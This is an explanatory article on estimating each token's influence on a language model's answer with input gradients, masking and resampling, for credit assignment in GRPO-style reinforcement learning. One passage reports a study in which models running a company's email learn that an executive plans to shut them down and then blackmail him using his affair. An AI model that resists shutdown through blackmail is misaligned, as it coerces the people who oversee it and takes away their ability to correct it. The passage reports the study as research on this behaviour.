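# Input gradients as an estimate of each token's influence on a language model's answer in reinforcement learning

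## Why reinforcement learning needs a measure of each token's influence

An input gradient is the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to its input. For a language model, whose input is text, it gives a rough estimate of how much each word influenced the output. Researchers have long used input gradients to explain the decisions of trained networks. In 2026 several groups also used them in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts a problem many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that succeeded. The usual method gives every word of a successful attempt the same credit. Input gradients can be used to make a rough estimate of which words the success depended on, and this takes little computation.

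### Training on problems with checkable answers

A language model processes text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Each token enters the model as a vector of numbers called its token embedding. In a forward pass, the model transforms these vectors layer by layer, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. To produce a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

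A backward pass goes in the opposite direction. It starts from a single number at the output, such as the probability of one token, and applies the chain rule to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every quantity that went into it. Training normally uses the derivatives with respect to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same pass also produces the derivatives with respect to the token embeddings, which are the input gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes over the same text.

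Reinforcement learning also needs a reward. Earlier systems took it from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to score responses. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks the final answer and returns a fixed reward if it is right and zero if it is not. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to mathematics and to tasks where a program can check whether instructions were followed. The model being trained is called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token, and one complete response sampled from it is called a rollout.

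A rollout can run to thousands of tokens, but the verifier returns one number for all of them. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much credit or blame each token should get for that number. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 56 credit-assignment methods, describes this problem as the shared bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models.

### One number for a whole rollout

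Most RLVR training doesn't address the problem. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. A token's advantage is then how much better the outcome was than predicted, so it can differ from one token to the next. Shao and colleagues objected that the second network is typically about as large as the policy and needs about as much memory, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the last one.

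GRPO does without the second network. For each question the policy generates a group of $G$ rollouts, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts in a group are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so a single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Some later work, including *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026), doesn't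 divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the original group would be +0.75 and −0.25.

For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the training step moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token $o_{i,t}$ after the question $q$ and all the earlier tokens. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage has an index $i$ for the rollout and no index $t$ for the token. Every token in the rollout gets the same number.

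GRPO adds two brakes. It clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at the time the policy generated the rollout. It also penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

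$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If $P$ puts 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on another, while $Q$ puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the order matters. The same formula also measures a token's influence, with $P$ as the model's distribution over answers when the token is present and $Q$ as the distribution without it.

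### What uniform credit reinforces

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang et al., 2026) includes a model's solution to a school math problem about a bag of cookies. Jen eats three-quarters of the bag on the first day and half of the rest on the second, and has eight cookies left. In the solution, x is the original number of cookies, so x/4 − x/8 = x/8 remain. Setting x/8 equal to 8 gives x = 8 × 8 = 64. Phrases such as "Now solve for x" appear between the calculations.

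Suppose this is one of the two correct rollouts in the group of eight. The word "Now" gets +1.73, and so does the last 8 in 8 × 8. Replacing "Now" with "So" would almost certainly have left the answer the same, but replacing the 8 with a 7 would have made it wrong. If a failed rollout sets up the equation correctly and then multiplies 8 by 8 to get 56, every token in it gets −0.58, so training makes the correct equation less likely along with the bad multiplication. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones but can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a rollout.

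Tokens that receive equal credit can still get updates of different sizes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave it. A filler word with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets one-fiftieth of the update that a token with a probability of 0.5 gets. Most of the waste comes from updating filler for which the policy had real alternatives, such as "Now" where it could have written "So".

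Uniform credit is right on average but noisy. "Now" appears in both right and wrong solutions, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel over enough rollouts. Li and colleagues model the advantage of a rollout as a sum of hidden contributions, one from each token. Under this model, the update to any one token in a 500-token rollout contains its own contribution and those of the 499 other tokens. Only averaging over many rollouts removes the other 499, and generating rollouts takes a lot of compute. The main reason to assign credit token by token is therefore to learn more from the same number of rollouts. But if a token's weight depends on what came later in the rollout, the updates are no longer guaranteed to point in the right direction on average.

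Another remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. This narrows down which tokens deserve credit, but Pala and colleagues point out that training such a model requires human labels or a separate automatic verifier. A single step can also contain hundreds of tokens. It takes less work to weight tokens by entropy, the policy's uncertainty when it chose the token. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty is a poor proxy for importance, because a policy can be very unsure about a stylistic choice that doesn't affect the answer.

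### One backward pass in place of many forward passes

The direct way to measure a token's influence is to change the token and see how the answer changes. For a rollout of T tokens, this takes T extra forward passes, because each pass tests one change. A backward pass from the answer, or from a reward model's score, gives the derivative with respect to all T embeddings at once. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would shift under a small change to that token's embedding. Multiplying that rate by the change that would remove the token estimates the result of the direct test. Several methods from 2026 compute such estimates during training and use them to divide the advantage or the reward unequally among the tokens.

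According to Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, testing each token directly takes N forward passes for a response of N tokens, while the gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass. For eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens each, that is 8,000 extra forward passes per question, compared with eight forward and eight backward passes. The difference in actual time is smaller. Li and colleagues timed the update phase of training with responses capped at 1,024 tokens. Their gradient method took 1.4 times as long as ordinary GRPO, while direct tests took 4.2 times as long when run in parallel batches and 18.7 times as long when run one after another. Even in parallel, direct tests make every update about four times as long, which is a large slowdown over a long training run.

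Estimating influence with a gradient has two complications. First, a verifier that returns 1 or 0 has no useful derivative, so the backward pass has to start from another quantity. Wu et al. use the score of a process reward model, while Li et al. and Pala et al. use the probabilities that the policy gives to its final answer. A token can strongly affect the policy's confidence in an answer whether or not the answer is right. Second, a derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but removing a token is a large change, so experiments are needed to determine how far to trust the estimate.

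Researchers also disagree about how to use a good estimate. Most of the methods give influential tokens more weight, but *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measures how sensitive the outcome is to each token and gives the more sensitive tokens less weight.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The technique comes from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a classifier's score for a given class of object. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, but close to any particular picture it is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. Their magnitudes rank the pixels and, plotted as an image, form a saliency map. An entry in a 2013 localisation challenge used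 these maps to locate objects, although it was trained without any information about where the objects were. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The paper ends with a plan to build saliency maps into training.

Reinforcement learning also faces the credit problem in games, where a reward can arrive long after the moves that earned it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of situations and actions, then redistributed the reward to the steps that contributed to the prediction. In the version they preferred, each step receives the difference between two consecutive predictions. They proved that redistributing reward within a sequence this way leaves the best policy unchanged.

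Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered plain derivatives, which earlier researchers had used to train policies, but decided against them. They argued that gradients can explode or vanish and, more importantly, that a derivative measures only how the output responds to a small change in an action, which can miss how much the action contributed. This is the second complication described above. Most of the 2026 methods, published eight years later, partly address it by combining the derivative with the embedding, so that the score approximates a contribution.

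The first attempts with language models used by-products of the forward pass. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided a reward model's score among the tokens of a response in proportion to their attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes its output. They used the last layer's weights, averaged over its attention heads. This adds almost no computation because the reward model has already computed the weights. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the overall score, and Pala and colleagues cite several studies against treating attention as a reliable sign of causal effect. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead used SHAP and LIME, two general-purpose methods that estimate what each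 part of an input contributes by altering the parts in many combinations and recording the output.

Input gradients entered language model training in the same year, though outside reinforcement learning in the strict sense. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the size of each token's input gradient to weight that token in a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Because the gradients were noisy, the paper blended them with a fixed bell curve that favours the middle of the response.

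Methods that use input gradients to weight tokens in reinforcement learning appeared in 2026. Li and colleagues published theirs in January. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, differentiated the verdict of a judge, which was a frozen copy of the original policy that checked responses against written criteria. Pala and colleagues differentiated the likelihood of the final answer in a June paper, and Wu and colleagues differentiated the score of a process reward model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also differentiated a reward model's score, but carried the derivative one step further back, to the scores from which the policy had chosen each token.

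## What it means for a token to influence an answer

A token influenced an answer if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without it. To measure this, a researcher has to decide what to put in the token's place and whether to keep the text that came after it. The same token can score high under one set of choices and close to zero under another.

### Masking a token in a finished solution

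The simplest measure keeps all the later text. In a method called OAR-P, Li and colleagues take a finished rollout and replace one token with a padding token, a filler symbol with no meaning of its own. They run the model over the altered text and compare its answer distribution with the original one. The masking influence of token $t$ is the KL divergence between the two:

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, P_{\text{final}}^{(t)}\right)$$

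$P_{\text{final}}$ is the model's distribution over answers after it has read the question and the whole rollout, and $P_{\text{final}}^{(t)}$ is the same distribution with token $t$ masked. If the model gives 90% probability to the answer 64 and 10% to 56, and masking a token makes the two equally likely, the token's influence is 0.37.

A language model outputs a distribution over only the next token, so Li and colleagues needed a substitute for the distribution over whole answers. They tried the next-token scores at the end of the text, the average of these scores across all positions in the answer, and the average log-probability of the answer's own tokens. Averaging the scores across the answer worked best.

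Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects masking influence to the reward. For any set $S$ of answers,

$$\left|P_{\text{final}}(S) - P_{\text{final}}^{(t)}(S)\right| \le \sqrt{I_t/2}$$

If $S$ is the set of answers the verifier accepts, this limits how much masking the token can change the model's probability of a correct answer. An influence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points, and an influence of 0.0002 allows at most 1.

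A token can influence the answer without changing the probability that it is correct. If 64 and 56 were both wrong in the example above, the influence would still be 0.37, but the probability of a correct answer would be zero with or without the token. The bound is uninformative when the influence is 2 or more, since any two probabilities differ by at most 1. It applies only to the distribution that was measured, and an average over the positions of an answer only approximates the model's chance of passing the verifier, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that models don't normally read text with a padding token in the middle of a solution, so using one may distort the result.

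A token with almost no masking influence can still matter to the outcome, because the later text usually depends on it. Their conclusion that such a token probably doesn't matter therefore doesn't follow.

### When later text repeats the answer

The solution to the cookie problem contains the step x = 8 × 8, followed by the line x = 64, and its last sentence gives the answer as 64. If the second 8 is masked, the model can still copy 64 from the next line, so its probability for 64 might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the remaining probability goes to a single other answer, that is an influence of about 0.003, which a filler word such as "Now" could match.

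But suppose the model had written only "x = 8 ×" and then produced a 7. It would probably have continued with x = 56 and given 56 as the answer. The 8 determined the answer through the text that followed.

The 8 therefore has a small direct effect and a large total effect. The direct effect of a token is its effect on the answer when the later text is held fixed. The total effect also includes whatever the token changes in the later text. Let $h$ be everything before the token, $y$ the token, $z$ the text between the token and the answer, and $a$ the answer. Then

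$$P(a \mid h, y) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, y)\, P(a \mid h, y, z)$$

The total effect of replacing $y$ is the change in the left-hand side, and both factors on the right can change. The direct effect keeps $z$ as the model wrote it, so only $P(a \mid h, y, z)$ can change.

An input gradient estimates only the token's direct effect. The backward pass runs over a finished rollout, where the later tokens are fixed inputs. The gradient includes the token's effect on the model's internal calculations at later positions, but not its effect on which tokens the model chose there. The model chose each of those tokens by a random draw, and the chain rule can't be applied through a random draw. For example, the gradient at the 8 doesn't reflect that a 7 would have led to 56.

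Restated answers have a strong effect on small models. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a model with 3 billion parameters finished solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, after corrupting the last third of each solution. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when that line alone was removed beforehand. In another test, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer when the reasoning was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. The effect was weaker in larger models. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Li and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their masking scores probably understate the influence of the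 early steps.

The steps in the models' solutions mattered while the models were writing them. Garcia tested models partway through their solutions and found that the answer was settled early in fewer than 5% of cases.

Solutions repeat other information besides the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that removed or altered one reasoning step at a time and left the others in place. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

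### Changing a token and regenerating the rest

A researcher can include the effect on later text by replacing a token, deleting everything after it and having the model continue from there. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, start from a correct solution that the model produces by always picking its most probable token. At each position, they substitute each of the second to $k$-th most probable tokens and generate a new ending. They call the original token critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues check their own scores with a version that tries only one alternative.

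The result is a yes or a no, and it depends on which alternatives the test includes and how well the model recovers from a bad step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a correct solution, cut off the rest and had Gemma-2-9B continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, the model continued as if the step had been right.

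The GSM8K errors were changed numbers and operators, while those in the other two sets were mostly misleading sentences, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. To separate the effect of the type of error from that of the problem's difficulty, Jia and Mu also put numerical errors into multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. These errors led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the GSM8K rate. How difficult the problem was for the model mattered far more than the type of error.

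The cookie problem is about as easy as those in GSM8K, so a capable model might write 8 × 7 and still arrive at 64. The total effect of the 8 would then also be small. A token's total effect therefore depends on both the token and the model, and it can shrink as training makes the model better at correcting mistakes.

### Resampling many continuations

A single new ending shows only one of the ways the model could have continued. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore compare distributions over many endings, and they do it for sentences instead of tokens. For a sentence $S_i$ they generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place. They generate another 100 from the point just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ and everything after it. Sometimes $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, which tells them little, so they keep only the continuations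 in which the two are dissimilar. The resampling influence of the sentence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\right)$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence kept and $A'$ is the final answer with a different one in its place.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this test to 20 solutions from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned earlier work had more influence than calculations. An older test interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately and records how much the sentence changed that answer. By this measure, calculations had the most influence. Bogdan and colleagues point out that a calculation may be necessary for the answer even when an earlier plan made it almost certain that the model would carry it out.

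They also estimated the direct effect of each sentence on each later one, by blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentence while keeping the later text. These estimates had a correlation with the resampling scores of only 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise explains part of the disagreement. Even so, a method that measured direct effects perfectly might predict total effects poorly.

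Resampling also takes far too much compute for routine use in training. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, scoring one solution takes 14,400 continuations. If each continuation generates half a solution on average, that is roughly 30 million tokens.

The same idea works for single tokens, with the reward in place of the answer distribution. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study which tokens GRPO ends up reinforcing. The paper defines a token's value as the average reward of continuations that start with it, minus the average reward of continuations sampled from the point just before it. The value is positive if the token raises the chance of success and negative if it lowers it.

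Fresh continuations can begin with the same token again, and this changes what the value means. If the policy gives the token probability $p$, and the success rate is $Q$ with the token and $Q'$ on average with the alternatives, the value works out to

$$(1 - p)(Q - Q')$$

Suppose the policy assigns 99% probability to the second 8 in 8 × 8, the 8 always leads to the right answer, and every alternative leads to a wrong one. The value of the 8 is then only 0.01. Bogdan and colleagues exclude repeats, so a token-level version of their measure would give the 8 a very large influence. Both results make sense, because a wrong digit would ruin the solution but the policy almost never writes one, so reinforcing the 8 would gain little.

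### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling repeatedly. After each new continuation, they find the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that point. The removed sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the idea no longer reappears. They then recompute the sentence's influence using only continuations in which the idea doesn't reappear.

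In the main test, a model handling a company's email reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The reasoning tested came from four models that went on to blackmail him. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them completely made almost no difference to the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. The ordinary resampling measure had given all types of sentence roughly similar scores despite this difference.

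Macar and colleagues also found that the source of the replacement text matters. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other models barely changed the rate of blackmail, while sentences of the same kind that the model had produced itself in that context reduced it by as much as 100%. A padding token is an extreme example of text that a model wouldn't have written, so this result is a reason to distrust masking. The evidence from math is more mixed, since handwritten sentences failed to affect the reasoning that came next in 9% of cases, against 32% for sentences the model had sampled.

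### Training with a direct test

In February 2026, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, published a training method that uses masking itself instead of a gradient estimate. They reduced the cost by masking spans, such as a whole calculation or sentence, and testing at most ten per rollout. A program finds the spans by searching for arithmetic expressions and sentence boundaries. Each span is replaced with padding tokens of the same length, and its importance is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the rollout's answer:

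$$I(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning, $r_{-s}$ the reasoning with span $s$ masked, and $a$ the answer. The method rescales the scores within each rollout to weights from 0.5 to 4 and multiplies the advantage by these weights. Tokens outside any span get a weight of 1, and answer tokens get 1.5.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K for 500 steps, with three random seeds each. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives every token the same advantage. The controls were random weights and weights inverted to favour the least important spans. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

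| Model | Masking weights | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

Masking weights scored highest on all three models, but the gains were only 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. The controls are more informative. Weights of up to 4 make the updates larger overall, which could have explained the gains, but random weights from the same range didn't help. Inverted weights did worse than equal ones on every model. The scores therefore seem to carry some information about which spans to reinforce.

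The extra forward passes made training take 32% to 74% longer. Khandoga and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for this, because the weighted runs matched the baseline's final accuracy after 100 to 225 steps. But the baseline's average accuracy over training was within 1.6 points of its final accuracy, so it must also have come close to that level early. The method did not help on a set of programming problems, where its best pass rate was 53.7%, against 54.2% with equal weights. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program's correctness depends on many parts at once, and that their search, which looks for arithmetic, misses the important parts of code.

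The method also has the problem with restated answers. One example is a solution to a problem about how many of 36 buffet dishes a man can eat if he avoids mango. The step that computes the number of fresh mango dishes scored 806 (the paper gives no units), while the final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, scored 102, the lowest in the solution. According to Khandoga and colleagues, the subtraction is mechanical once the mango dishes have been counted. A simpler explanation for the low score is that the next line repeats the result. That line scored only 190, perhaps because the model could copy the number from the subtraction. When two lines contain the same result, masking them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

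### Influential but wrong

A token can have a large influence on a wrong answer. In the buffet study, spans from incorrect solutions scored slightly higher on average than spans from correct ones (235 versus 221). This is useful when the weights multiply a negative advantage, because training then suppresses the mistake that caused the failure more strongly. But correct steps in a failed rollout can be influential too. In the failed cookie solution that ends in 56, the correct equation may get a high weight, and training would then suppress it more than if all tokens got equal credit.

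Confusing influence with correctness can also lead to wrong conclusions about the data. Khandoga and colleagues found that masking made the answer more likely for 3.5% of spans, which they call distractors. Because 76% of distractors came from incorrect solutions, they suggest that wordy reasoning is associated with failure. But 83% of all the spans they analysed came from incorrect solutions, so distractors were no more common in incorrect solutions than in correct ones. Also, a distractor in an incorrect solution makes a wrong answer less likely.

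Bogdan and colleagues studied a model's solution to the problem of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. As the model pursues its first idea, from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily. In the thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. A KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that lowers this share from one that raises it.

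*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) handles this by scoring each step twice: once for how strongly later reasoning depends on it, and once for whether it moves the model towards the correct answer. For the second score, let $L_i$ be the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of the correct answer right after step $i$. The score of the step is

$$\Delta_i = L_i - L_{i-1}$$

which is positive for progress and negative for a step in the wrong direction. This requires knowing the correct answer, which is available in most RLVR training. But it measures only the immediate change. In the binary-digits problem, Bogdan and colleagues found that making the model answer at once missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the decision to convert the number paid off only after the model had done the conversion. A score based on the immediate probability of the correct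 answer could miss it for the same reason.

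## How one backward pass gives every token a score

Gradient methods predict the result of a masking test without running it. They approximate the model's output as a linear function of each token's embedding, then use the slope at the original text to estimate how far the output would fall if the token were masked.

### From a masking test to a dot product

Let $E = (e_1, \dots, e_T)$ be the token embeddings of a finished rollout, and let $f(E)$ be a single number that represents the outcome, such as the log-probability of the answer. To test token $t$ directly, a researcher replaces $e_t$ with a baseline embedding $e_\varnothing$, a vector that stands for "this token is absent", and records how far the output falls:

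$$I_t = f(E) - f(E_{t \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

The backward pass supplies the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{e_t} f(E)$, a vector with one derivative for each entry of the embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion uses this gradient to extend $f$ in a straight line from the token's embedding to the baseline:

$$f(E_{t \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx f(E) + g_t \cdot (e_\varnothing - e_t)$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives the estimate:

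$$I_t \approx g_t \cdot (e_t - e_\varnothing)$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Removing a token with a positive score should lower the output, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. If the baseline is the zero vector, the formula becomes $g_t \cdot e_t$, which is gradient × input.

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that removing one input changes the output by the first-order Taylor term plus all the higher-order terms in that input alone. Gradient × input keeps only the first-order term, so its error depends on how sharply the output curves between the token's embedding and the baseline.

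The backward pass starts from the single number $f(E)$ and moves down through the layers. At each layer it computes one vector for every position, using the vectors from the layer above and values stored during the forward pass. The vectors at the bottom are the $T$ gradients. A token can affect the answer directly or through later positions that depend on it, and the chain rule adds up the contributions from all of these paths.

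The only remaining computation is one dot product per token. For 1,000 tokens with embeddings of 4,000 numbers each, that takes 4 million multiplications. A forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over the same text takes more than ten trillion arithmetic operations.

One backward pass covers only one output. Zhang and colleagues have a judge check each response against several criteria, and they compute separate gradients for each criterion the response meets.

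### A model with two inputs

A toy model shows how good the estimate can be. Suppose a text has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log-probability of the answer is

$$f(a, b) = \log \sigma(2a + 0.5b - 1), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With $a = b = 1$, the input to the sigmoid $\sigma$ is 1.5, so the answer's probability is 0.82. The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, or 0.18 here. Multiplying this by the coefficients 2 and 0.5 gives the two gradients. Since both inputs equal 1, these are also the gradient × input scores.

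| Input | Gradient × input | Actual fall when the input is set to zero | Probability of the answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| $b$ | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The ranking is right, but the estimate for $a$ is less than half of the true effect. The slope rises from 0.18 at the starting point to 0.62 when $a$ reaches zero, but the estimate uses 0.18 for the whole distance. The estimate for $b$ is closer because removing $b$ is a smaller change. Integrated gradients takes more computation but reduces this error by averaging the gradient between the starting point and zero.

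The error in credit assignment is smaller than the error in the scores. If credit were divided in proportion to the estimates, $a$ would get 80% of it, compared with 87% under the direct test.

Adding up the scores is riskier. Zhang and colleagues justify gradient × input partly on the grounds that, to first order, the scores of all the tokens sum to the change in the output when every embedding is set to zero. In the toy model the scores sum to 0.46, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the log-probability by 1.11. Even the two direct tests sum to only 0.88, because neither includes the effect of removing both inputs at once. Setting every embedding to zero in a thousand-token response is a much larger change, so there is little reason to expect the sum to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't need an accurate sum, because it divides the reward among the tokens according to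 a softmax of their scores, which depends only on the differences between scores.

Real networks curve in more complicated ways than a sigmoid. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) compares the gradient estimate with direct tests in a small model of proteins, where the tokens are amino acids. Each method was used to choose the 5% of a protein's amino acids that most affected a given property, and those were then masked to change the property. Choosing by gradient, with the model's mask token as the baseline, changed the property by only 5% less on average than choosing by direct tests, and was about 100 times faster. This is encouraging, but the comparison tested only whether the gradient could pick out a good 5%, and a method that gives every token of a rollout its own weight also depends on the order of the other 95%.

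### What stands in for an absent token

Gradient × input compares the text with a baseline of zero embeddings, which the model never receives as input because no token has an embedding of zero. Zhang and colleagues choose this baseline for simplicity and note that another is possible. Wu and colleagues instead use the padding token of their reward model, and found that the choice of baseline affected the trained policy's accuracy.

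The choice of baseline can also change which tokens score highest. The estimate equals $g_t \cdot e_t - g_t \cdot e_\varnothing$, and the second term varies between tokens because their gradients differ. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (2, −2). With a baseline of zero, it scores 2 − 2 = 0. With a baseline of (0, 1), the embedding minus the baseline is (1, 0), so the token scores 2.

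Hu and colleagues replace the idea of an absent token with that of an average one. Their baseline is the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities that the policy gave to each token at that position. The score then estimates how much better the sampled token is than a typical draw from the policy. If the policy gave the token probability $p$, the difference between its embedding and this baseline is

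$$e_t - \bar{e}_t = (1 - p)(e_t - \bar{e}_t^{\,\text{other}})$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the weighted mean and $\bar{e}_t^{\,\text{other}}$ is the weighted mean of the alternatives only. The factor $1 - p$, which also appeared in the token values that Cheng and colleagues measured by resampling, shrinks the score of any token that the policy was almost sure to write. Unlike those values, the gradient score covers only the direct effect.

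### Four scores from the same gradient

Researchers turn the gradient into a score in four common ways, and these can disagree completely. The table applies them to three invented tokens, with zero as the baseline.

| Score | Token 1: embedding (1, 1), gradient (2, −2) | Token 2: embedding (1, 1), gradient (1, 1) | Token 3: embedding (0.1, 0.1), gradient (−4, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.83 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
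| Signed dot product | 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Absolute dot product | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Norm of the elementwise product | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The tokens rank differently in each row. Only the signed dot product estimates how removing a token would change the output. The other scores each discard part of that information.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, regardless of its direction. It measures how much the output would respond to a small change in the embedding in the most effective direction, but removing the token moves the embedding in a specific direction, which may be different. Token 3 has the largest gradient norm, but removing it changes little because its embedding is already close to zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the norm as a measure of sensitivity, which the dot product with the embedding converts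 into an estimate of importance.

The absolute dot product discards the sign, so a token that supports the output and one that works against it can get the same score. Li and colleagues use it, as do Wu and colleagues when dividing a step's reward among its tokens. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the sign, so that tokens with negative scores lost reward. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks was 53.8% without the sign, 52.6% with it, and 50.6% when all tokens in a step shared its reward equally. They suggest that positive and negative scores within a step were out of balance.

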